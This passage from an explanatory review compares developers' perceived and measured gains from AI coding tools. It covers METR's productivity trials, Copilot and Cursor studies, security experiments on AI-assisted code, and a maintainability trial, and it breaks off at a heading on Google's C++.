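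The trial had only sixteen developers, and these explanations rest on even smaller groups of them. The paper originally showed a speedup of about 25% for the one developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, which suggested that practice might reverse the slowdown. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

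### The quality of the submitted work

Becker and colleagues found little sign that the slowdown came from developers submitting worse code with AI and then having to repair it after review. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on a task after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also read the changes and judged that the AI-assisted ones did not appear to be of lower quality. They did not score the changes, and their impression is weak evidence about faults that surface months later.

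Three quarters of the developers in the METR trial said they read every line of AI-written code, compared with a quarter of the people Latif and colleagues surveyed in Bangladesh. All of the METR developers said they had to modify the code, and 56% often made major changes. Their projects had strict reviewers, and every developer said they submitted only high-quality work.

The developers therefore seem to have kept up quality by spending more time, which fits the idea that much of AI's speed comes from less checking. But the trial didn't vary how much people checked, so it can't show that checking less would have made them faster. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on the AI tasks with usable recordings, which is too little to explain the whole slowdown by itself.

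### A Copilot trial in which developers guessed too low

Developers don't always overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot and the other 50 no AI, and timed each programmer until the code first passed all twelve automated tests. Among the 35 in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%.

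Participants then estimated how much Copilot had raised their productivity, and the average answer was 35%. If they meant 35% more output per hour, that equals about 26% less time, which is less than half the measured saving. If they meant 35% less time, their estimate was still 21 points too low. The interval around the measured saving runs from 21% to 89%, so the true saving might have been close to their estimate.

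The control group, who had not used Copilot but had watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35%. Using Copilot for about an hour evidently did little to change people's estimates of its effect on speed, though it raised the price they would consider paying from about $17 to $27 a month. METR's developers similarly forecast a saving of 24% and, after weeks of timed work, believed it had been 20%. People in both trials guessed a moderate gain, but the measured effect was a 19% slowdown in METR's trial and a saving of more than half in the Copilot trial. Perceived speed may depend more on what people expect of AI than on what happens while they use it.

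The trials differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. The web server was a small new program of a kind common in AI training data, and the programmers did not have to fit it into existing code. Peng and colleagues also paid up to $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, whereas METR paid by the hour. METR had considered bonuses but worried that people would sacrifice quality to earn them. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality beyond the twelve tests, and acknowledge that Copilot could lower it if programmers are less attentive. Several of these researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell the tool.

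### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Six months later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial's data had become unreliable, mainly because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a task takes when AI is allowed:

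| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

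The missing developers and tasks are the main problem. More people than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost many of the keenest users. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

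A trial can miss much of the benefit of AI when developers withhold tasks. Suppose Dana has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI saves her 6 minutes on each of eight tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other two. Across all ten, she saves 148 of 600 minutes, or about 25%. If she withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore considers its estimates probable lower bounds, though it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing.

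Timing the work was also difficult because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer counts the same hour in full for both tasks, AI-assisted work looks slower than it is. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The trial then compared times for work of different quality. The time saved understates AI's benefit if AI led developers to write more tests, and overstates it if AI led them to accept rougher code.

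### How much could the missing tasks matter?

TFD (2026), an independent analyst, used METR's published data to examine how much the effect of AI varied. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found a speedup of 6% over the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster.

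These figures support METR's worry, since the tasks people expected AI to help with most did show larger gains. The expectations again seem to have been too high, because the gains were modest even on those tasks. TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable in the data. This gave a speedup of 20%.

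TFD chose assumptions that lean towards large effects and does not present 20% as a best guess. The allowance could still be too small, because the developers who refused to take part may gain far more than anyone who stayed. The difference between 12% and 5% is also uncertain, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, settled on a cut-off that gave a larger contrast, and reports no uncertainty intervals.

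### Three times the speed, up to twice the value

Because its experiment was running into problems, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

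The two answers can differ even if nobody exaggerates, because AI changes which tasks people take on. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between writing documents and changing code. In one example, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

| | Documents per day | Code changes per day | Hours this work takes by hand | Hours with AI |
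|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Day with AI | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

Her old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so on the old tasks she is 1.67 times as fast. Her new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, so on the new tasks she is 3 times as fast. To measure value, the example assumes that documents and code changes are both needed:

value = √(documents × code changes)

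This rises from √3.2, or about 1.8, to √16, or 4, so the new day is worth about 2.2 times the old one. The engineer could truthfully report that she is three times as fast and that her work is a little over twice as valuable, which is close to what the survey found.

The value gain lies between the two speed gains because speed on the old tasks leaves out the benefit of doing more of what AI makes faster, while speed on the new tasks counts all work at the time it would have taken without AI, including work that nobody would have done if it took that long. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. An academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast on the new tasks, even if the website hardly matters.

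Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated how long AI-assisted code would take to write by hand. It too treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers would build less or build differently without AI.

However, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this ordering only for someone who divides their time to get the most value from it. The ordering also requires accurate beliefs about how much AI helps with each task, and in METR's first trial developers' beliefs were far from accurate. METR accepts that the order could even reverse in practice.

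Value in this sense is also broader than code quality. The survey defined it as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". A badly built feature can still be valuable if customers want it. So a developer could report three times the speed, one and a half times the value and slightly worse code without contradicting herself.

### Reasons to doubt the survey answers

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suggests that staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, may have corrected for it or overcorrected. It also suggests that they may do different work or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that staff corrected for the gap without overcorrecting. If so, telling people that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them would change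 their answers without changing their work.

METR also examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

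Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusually strong views on AI. In retrospect, respondents estimated the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. At about that time, participants in METR's first trial believed AI had cut their task time by 20%, which is a similar gain because it means working 1.25 times as fast. However, the timed tasks showed a slowdown. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so some may have gained, but the similarity of the two estimates doesn't mean either is accurate.

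### Later measurements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, worked out what this might mean for the value of a researcher's work. In the simplest version, if a person spent a share β of their time on code before AI and now produces M times as much of it, their total output rises by

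M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

when half the time went on code. After allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Anthropic's staff had themselves reported a median gain of 4 times in March 2026.

The productivity estimate depends on a judgement about the code itself, because it assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Kwa checked this assumption against METR's first trial, where ten developers had finished tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If AI-era code takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4, and the estimated gain falls by about a fifth, from 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1.

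METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the company's overall pace, not individual developers. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR drew partly on staff surveys, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result makes real gains from AI more plausible, but it can't show whether any one developer's estimate of their own speed gain is accurate.

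METR has also tried a design that avoids withheld tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave everyone the same job, making an AI training script run faster. They randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

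Because everyone does the same task, nobody can withhold the work that AI does best or switch to something easier. The comparison also holds one aspect of quality constant, since it measures how soon people reach the same running time. However, a script that runs fast can still be hard to maintain. No group worked without AI, so the 1.8 describes only the change from one model to the next. The note reports a pilot and received less review than METR's full research posts.

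## Perceived quality against tested quality: security experiments

Developers' beliefs about the security of their code are easier to test than their beliefs about their speed, which took METR months of timed work to test. A researcher can type a database command into a login page's name field, see whether the program runs it, and on the same day ask the developer who wrote it whether she thinks the page is safe.

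### Five small tasks

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, 85% of them students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web.

Two researchers rated each answer secure, partially secure or insecure, using rules written for each task. One task was to open files only inside a particular folder. Two common ways to escape such a folder are a path containing ".." and a shortcut file that points elsewhere. An answer that blocked both was rated secure, and one that blocked only one was rated partially secure.

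| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a secret key | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas, in C | 21% | 14% |

The assistant's code often worked but used an unsafe method. One participant got signing code from the assistant, added a missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer. The tests checked that the program produced signatures but not whether an attacker could forge one.

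According to the paper's abstract, the AI group wrote significantly less secure code, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI (p = 0.056). The control group had only 14 people, so each one counts for seven percentage points. The database result is also reported inconsistently. In the text, the share of people who wrote code open to a database attack is 36% for the AI group and 7% for the control group, but the paper's breakdown of the answers gives 21% for the control group. With that figure, the difference could easily be due to chance.

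Participants also rated how secure they thought each of their answers was, and the AI group's average rating was higher than the control group's on every task. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without. People who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers. The signing task showed a similar gap (3.53 against 1.0), but it means little because only one person with AI solved that task securely.

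### Habits that went with safer code

Participants who repeatedly used the assistant's last output as their next prompt were less likely to produce secure code. Those who changed the assistant's temperature, which controls how varied its output is, did better. On the encryption task, 20% of them gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't change it. Participants with security experience copied the assistant's output less often on most tasks.

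Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. They take this as a sign that secure code needs informed editing, though participants may have written some of those answers without the assistant's output. Participants also chose these habits themselves, and those who are comfortable with programming tools may both experiment with the settings and know more about security.

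### A two-week assignment in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language where memory-handling mistakes are common and often dangerous. A randomly chosen half got short code suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then read every submission together and marked the security bugs without knowing which group the code came from.

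The researchers tested whether AI assistance made code unacceptably worse, which they defined as having at least 10% more severe bugs per line than the control group's code. They borrowed the 10% margin from medical trials. The assisted group had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line, depending on which functions the researchers counted. The evidence against a 10% increase was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

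The assisted students' code was slightly safer per line but slightly less safe per function. The assisted group had 451 severe bugs in 204 functions that compiled, or 2.21 each, while the control group had 290 in 139, or 2.09 each. The assisted group had 56% more severe bugs in total because they finished more of the assignment. Whether their code counts as worse quality depends on how much the extra functions were worth.

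### Why the two results differ

In the C assignment, the most common bug was failing to check for a null pointer, and students made this mistake with and without AI. In the assisted group, students wrote about 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the model's suggestions were about as faulty as the students' own code. Perry's tasks more often required choosing a safe library or cipher. People without AI had to look for one, and some found warnings or better options along the way, whereas people with AI had no reason to look once the assistant gave them a working answer.

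Perry's one C task also showed no clear harm from AI, which suggests that the type of task matters more than the difference between the two groups of students. The tools also differed, since students in Sandoval's trial saw suggestions of a few lines at most, while Perry's participants could ask for a whole function and paste it in. Sandoval and colleagues did not ask students how secure they thought their code was, so their trial can't show whether AI made anyone overconfident.

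### Professional developers and newer models

Both trials used models that are long obsolete. The closest recent match is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 44 professional Java developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The tasks were to connect securely to a server and to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told all participants that their code would be checked for security.

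| Result (22 developers in each column) | Server, with Copilot | Server, without AI | Gmail, with Copilot | Gmail, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 14 | 26 | 23 | 62 |
| Working programs | 22 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers who believed theirs was secure | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |

Copilot made the developers much faster and, on the harder task, twice as likely to finish, but it made no significant difference to security. Across the two tasks, 31 of 44 developers believed their solution was secure, both with Copilot and without it. They were badly overconfident about security, but using Copilot didn't increase their overconfidence.

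A single known weakness was enough to fail a program. None of the server programs, for example, checked that the security certificate belonged to the server they were contacting. Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards but missed several weaknesses in the Gmail programs.

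Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, found a similar gap in a larger trial. They asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a small website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, as assigned. Among the 138 whose sites worked, security scores averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, and the differences were not statistically significant. The developers rated the security of their own work at an average of 5.23, 5.41 and 5.48 on a seven-point scale. Both ratings and scores rose slightly from group to group, so here too AI doesn't seem to have widened the gap.

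The results differed greatly by type of weakness. Insecure password storage fell from 40% of sites without AI to about 19% with it. But more than 90% of sites in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a command. Only four participants mentioned doing anything about it, and people can't take a weakness into account when rating their code if they haven't thought of it.

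### Judging correctness

Developers also misjudge whether code is correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right). The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Poor explanations in plain English made them more confident than no explanation.

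Suppose an AI tool writes 100 assertions, of which 20 are wrong. At these rates, a reviewer would accept about 59 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Reading all 100 would therefore reduce the share of wrong assertions only from 20% to about 15%. Automated tests can make checking less work, as in Dana's case, but if AI writes the tests, somebody still has to notice the bad tests.

### Agents

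No published experiment seems to have compared developers' ratings of the security of code they produced with the agents of late 2025 or 2026 with researchers' tests of that code. The evidence on agents covers only the security of the code, not how secure developers thought it was. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a benchmark in which agents wrote code without human developers, more than 70% of the working code had weaknesses an attacker could exploit. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, used an automated scanner and found that vibe-coded commits introduced weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone. People may vibe-code different kinds of projects from the ones they write by hand, so the agents may not account for the whole difference.

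*From Preventive to Reactive* observed 15 professional engineers using AI assistants and found that their thinking about security shifted from writing code to reviewing it. If that is typical, a developer's confidence in agent-written code depends mainly on how well she reviews it. Latif and colleagues found in Bangladesh that developers who review code lightly miss more bugs.

### What developers say about AI code in general

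Surveys seem to contradict the experiments, because they find that developers are wary of the security of AI-generated code. For *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) surveyed 105 developers, many of them students or hobbyists, from May to July 2024. Of these, 25% were confident in the security of AI-generated code compared with their own, and 43% were not. While 61% said they spent less time writing code, 44% said they spent more time on security reviews.

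However, the survey asked about AI's code, while the experiments asked developers about their own finished work. Developers can distrust the tool and still believe they have caught its mistakes. Jost's participants who used Gemini rated their trust in it to write secure code at just over 4 out of 7, but rated the security of the solutions they wrote with its help at about 5.4.

Kudriavtseva and colleagues also asked people to rate their own skill at writing secure code with and without AI. About 20% rated themselves higher with AI and 24% lower. Juniors' ratings tended to be higher with AI and seniors' lower. In the most experienced group, 70% called themselves advanced without AI and 10% with it. The paper reports that self-rated skill and experience correlated at 0.94 without AI and −0.03 with it. Ranking the average ratings of the six experience groups reproduces both correlations exactly,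 so they almost certainly describe six averages, not 105 people. The correlation across individuals would be weaker.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that scientists with more programming experience were more confident of completing a task alone (r = 0.28), but experience had no relation to their confidence in the AI tool (r = −0.01).

### What overconfidence does to a survey correlation

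Call the difference between a developer's rating of her code and its tested quality her overrating. Then

covariance(speed, rated quality) = covariance(speed, tested quality) + covariance(speed, overrating)

Covariance is unscaled correlation, so the two have the same sign. Suppose that faster developers write slightly worse code, with a correlation of −0.3 between speed and tested quality, and that tested quality and overrating are independent and have equal variance.

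| Overrating | Correlation between speed and rated quality |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | −0.3 |
| Varies, but not with speed | −0.3 / √2 ≈ −0.21 |
| Correlates with speed at 0.5 | (−0.3 + 0.5) / √2 ≈ +0.14 |

If all developers overrate their code equally, the correlation between speed and quality doesn't change, although more people may report gains in both. If overrating varies at random, the correlation looks weaker than it is. A survey can falsely show speed and quality rising together only if faster developers overrate their code more than slower ones do.

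Perry's results tend to support that last case, because the AI group was more confident despite its weaker code. Mousavi's tend to support the first, since Copilot saved a lot of time but did not change confidence. The newer study is probably the better guide because it used professionals and a better model. Neither study reports whether the fastest individuals were the most overconfident.

Surveys usually ask whether AI has made code better or worse, not whether the code is good. A developer who overrates her code equally with and without AI can still be right about the change. The developers in Mousavi's study would have been right to say that Copilot made no difference to security, even though most wrongly thought their programs were safe.

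### What the experiments leave out

Participants wrote small programs for strangers, and no colleague reviewed the code before release. Mousavi and colleagues timed the work but didn't ask developers how much time they thought Copilot had saved, so the study can't show how perceived speed relates to perceived security.

The largest omission from the security experiments is maintainability. An expert can find a missing security check as soon as a developer writes the code, but a developer's rating of maintainability is a prediction. Researchers can test it only by giving the finished code to other people and measuring how easily they can change it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes itself as the first randomised trial to study the maintainability of code written by AI-assisted developers.

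## Speed and quality both measured: the Cursor study and a maintainability trial

Two studies measured both speed and maintainability and reached different conclusions. In open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor, developers produced much more code for about two months, while warnings and complexity rose and stayed high. In a trial that gave AI-assisted code to new developers, the researchers found no clear sign that the code was harder or easier to extend.

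### How the researchers detected Cursor

Cursor can edit many files at once, run commands and test its own changes. Teams can keep standing instructions for it in a project file, and the project's history shows when somebody first added that file. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used this date as the date of adoption in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They found such files in 3,306 GitHub projects and kept the 806 with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), a cutoff that excludes most coursework and toy projects. The typical project had three contributors.

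To build a comparison group, the Cursor study estimated how likely each GitHub project was to adopt Cursor, based on the project's age and recent activity. It then matched each adopter with similar projects in the same programming language that never adopted Cursor. This gave 1,380 controls, and the main analysis used 801 adopters and 1,172 controls.

The instruction file shows somebody tried Cursor, but not how much they used it or whether their colleagues did. Developers can also use Cursor without adding the file, and use ChatGPT in a browser without leaving any trace. At least some of the adopters probably had other AI tools too, since 382 of them had files suggesting this. The study therefore compares Cursor with the usual mix of tools in 2024 and 2025, not with coding without AI.

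### Difference-in-differences

He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In an invented example, one project adopts Cursor and a similar one doesn't:

| Lines added per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that adopts Cursor | 4,000 | 6,000 | +50% |
| Similar project without Cursor | 3,000 | 3,600 | +20% |

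Some of the adopter's 50% increase may have had other causes, since the other project grew by 20% without Cursor, perhaps because both released new versions that spring. If the adopter would also have grown by 20% without Cursor, it would have added 4,800 lines. It actually added 6,000, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 6,000 / 4,800 = 1.25, or 25% more.

The estimate is valid only if the two projects would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If the developers adopted Cursor because they were about to build a large new feature, much of the 25% would have happened anyway. Stray and colleagues' comparison of Copilot users and non-users in Norway depends on the same assumption.

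With hundreds of projects that adopted Cursor in different months, He and colleagues needed a model:

log(outcome) = μ(i) + λ(t) + Γ·Z(i,t) + ε(i,t)

As in Cheng and colleagues' model for Google, μ and λ account for lasting differences between projects and for events that affect them all, while Z covers things that change, such as a project's size and number of contributors. The researchers in the Cursor study fitted the model only to months without Cursor, used it to predict what adopters would have done without it, and compared the predictions with what happened. Before adoption, the trends of adopters and controls did not differ significantly, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

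### More code for two months, more warnings for longer

He and colleagues counted each project's monthly commits and lines added, and ran SonarQube, Sonar's automated code checker, on each project. It counts warnings about possible faults and measures the share of duplicated lines and "cognitive complexity", a score for how hard the code is to follow. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

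| Measure | Main estimate | Approximate 95% interval | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% | −0.7% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% | −10.5% |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% | −3.8% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% | −0.3% |

The average increase in lines reflects a short burst. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as the model predicted. Commits were up by about 55% that month and 15% the next. After two months, neither measure was significantly above the prediction, but warnings and complexity stayed high.

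The last column comes from a different version of difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect separately for the projects that adopted in each month and then averages the results. This method also finds a rise in lines, but no significant change in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues point out that many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects, which makes it less precise. Low precision doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because the upper ends of its intervals, about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, are well below the main estimates. The methods also differ in how they adjust for changes in a project after adoption. He and colleagues say they can't settle the disagreement and advise caution about the quality results.

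### Why the extra output faded

Messy code could have slowed the projects down, so He and colleagues used a second kind of model to estimate how a project's complexity in one month affects the lines it adds in the next. Busy months can raise both, so they used the values from two and three months earlier to isolate the part of complexity that the current month's events could not have caused.

The estimated coefficient was −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings. Both sides of the model are in logarithms, so doubling a project's complexity would mean about 39% fewer lines the next month (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61), and doubling its warnings would mean about 33% fewer. The paper's text gives larger reductions, 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't follow from these coefficients.

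The typical project's complexity did not double. A rise of 41.6% would reduce output by

1 − 1.416^−0.718 ≈ 22%

That effect is real, but too small to cancel a burst of three to five times the usual output. He et al. calculate that complexity would have to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel Cursor's boost, which they consider unlikely. In the abstract they call the two quality measures "major factors" in the slowdown, but in the discussion they say the measures probably don't explain all of it.

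He and colleagues suggest that developers may also have lost interest. People try a new tool on tasks that suit it, get frustrated when it struggles with harder ones, and stop using it. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction file, the gain in output continued, which fits this explanation. But people are more likely to edit such a file when they are doing a lot of work, which might explain the edits. Volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees whose company has paid for it, so the pattern in companies may differ.

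In the second model, project size accounted for most of the rise in warnings and complexity. With size held constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. This suggests that a project using Cursor gets roughly as many warnings as any other project of its size, but reaches that size sooner. The first model also adjusted for size and found much larger effects, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

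### What warnings can't show

He et al. also looked at 195,010 individual warnings to see which kinds had increased. They could not recover every warning, so these figures describe a convenience sample. The figures are also not adjusted for what would have happened without Cursor.

| Type of warning | New per project per month, before Cursor | After |
|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.2 | 33.5 |
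| Leftovers, such as unused variables and to-do notes | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Complexity, such as deeply nested code | 7.6 | 22.9 |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Security | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Outdated programming interfaces | 17.8 | 13.4 |

Most of the added warnings concern style and tidiness. An unconventional variable name and a password stored in the code each count as one warning, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm the code could do. Some warnings are false alarms. He et al. describe the total as an estimate of the effort needed to review possible problems.

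SonarQube also misses faults that depend on what the program is supposed to do. If Dana's login page lets in people whose accounts have expired, the code may still be tidy and produce no warning. The complexity score was designed with human-written code in mind, and He et al. leave open whether it is a fair measure for code that mostly AI tools will read and change.

### Passing the code to another developer

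*Echoes of AI* measured maintainability by asking other people to change the code. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Of the 151 people who completed it, 95% were professional developers. The lead researcher, Markus Borg, works for CodeScene, which sells the code-quality score that the study used.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Thirty-nine used AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 worked without them. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. However, the researchers gave the AI tools to people who already used AI regularly and liked it, rather than assigning them at random, because they thought others might not follow the instructions. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways, and the AI group did include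 more Java beginners.

The second phase was a randomised trial. The researchers gave each of 75 new developers a solution from the first phase and asked them to extend it without AI. Forty received AI-assisted code and 35 received code written without AI.

| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Code without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
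| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |

CodeScene's CodeHealth score falls when a file contains patterns that make code hard to follow. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the trial found no evidence that AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. It also didn't show that the two kinds of code were equally maintainable, because the interval for time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is about a fifth of the time the other group needed.

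The researchers calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With 75, they had only a 57% chance of detecting one and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times were also noisy because almost half of the participants in the two phases took breaks. The researchers mostly replaced their recorded times with the participants' own estimates, so even this measure of speed depends partly on memory.

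A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the effect, was similarly inconclusive on time. The probability that code from a habitual AI user was quicker to extend was 76% with a neutral starting assumption and 38% or 39% with a pessimistic one. In the same analysis, CodeHealth was slightly higher when a habitual AI user had written the original code, by 0.10 points (0.02 to 0.19). The difference between original developers with beginner and advanced Java skills was larger, at 0.16 points.

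### Why the results differ

The results are less contradictory than they look because the studies measured different things.

| | He and colleagues | *Echoes of AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Open-source projects, often with several contributors | Individuals working on one small application |
| Length of the work | Everything a project did for months | One feature, usually a few hours |
| Time horizon | About six months after adoption | One handover to a new developer |
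| Comparison | Cursor against the usual mix of tools | AI against no AI |
| Measure of quality | Warnings and complexity in the whole project | Time to extend the code, CodeHealth and test coverage |

The difference between a total and an average matters most. Suppose Dana's project has 10,000 lines of code and a complexity score of 1,000. With AI it grows to 14,000 lines and a score of 1,400. Total complexity has risen by 40%, but complexity per line is unchanged. CodeHealth is an average across files, so it would hardly change. A new developer who adds one small feature might notice nothing, while the project's maintainers have 40% more code to understand.

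In the trial's first phase, no one working without AI added more than 660 lines, while four AI users added more than 2,000. One of them added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library. Such large additions were not typical, as the median was 123 lines with AI and 166 without. The two people who added the most lines also had the highest CodeHealth scores. The researchers warn that careless use of AI could inflate codebases even if each file is easy to read.

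Time could also explain part of the gap. Shortcuts add up as changes build on one another, which is unlikely to happen much in a single handover. The recipe application was kept small so that newcomers could learn it quickly, so the trial could not test how AI affects the overall design of a large system. However, the trial assigned solutions to participants at random, so it could isolate the effect of the code itself, whereas He and colleagues had to rely on matched projects.

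Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviewed 67 sources and offers a more general explanation for such conflicts. Farrag argues that results depend on how abstract the task is, how mature the codebase is and how experienced the developer is. AI helps most with well-defined tasks in new code, while in mature code the time spent checking can exceed the time saved. The first two factors fit the trial, which set one clear task in a small application. Experience fits less well, because most participants were seasoned professionals. Farrag screened the sources without a second independent reviewer, and the explanation organises other people's findings without testing them.

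### AI-written C++ at Google

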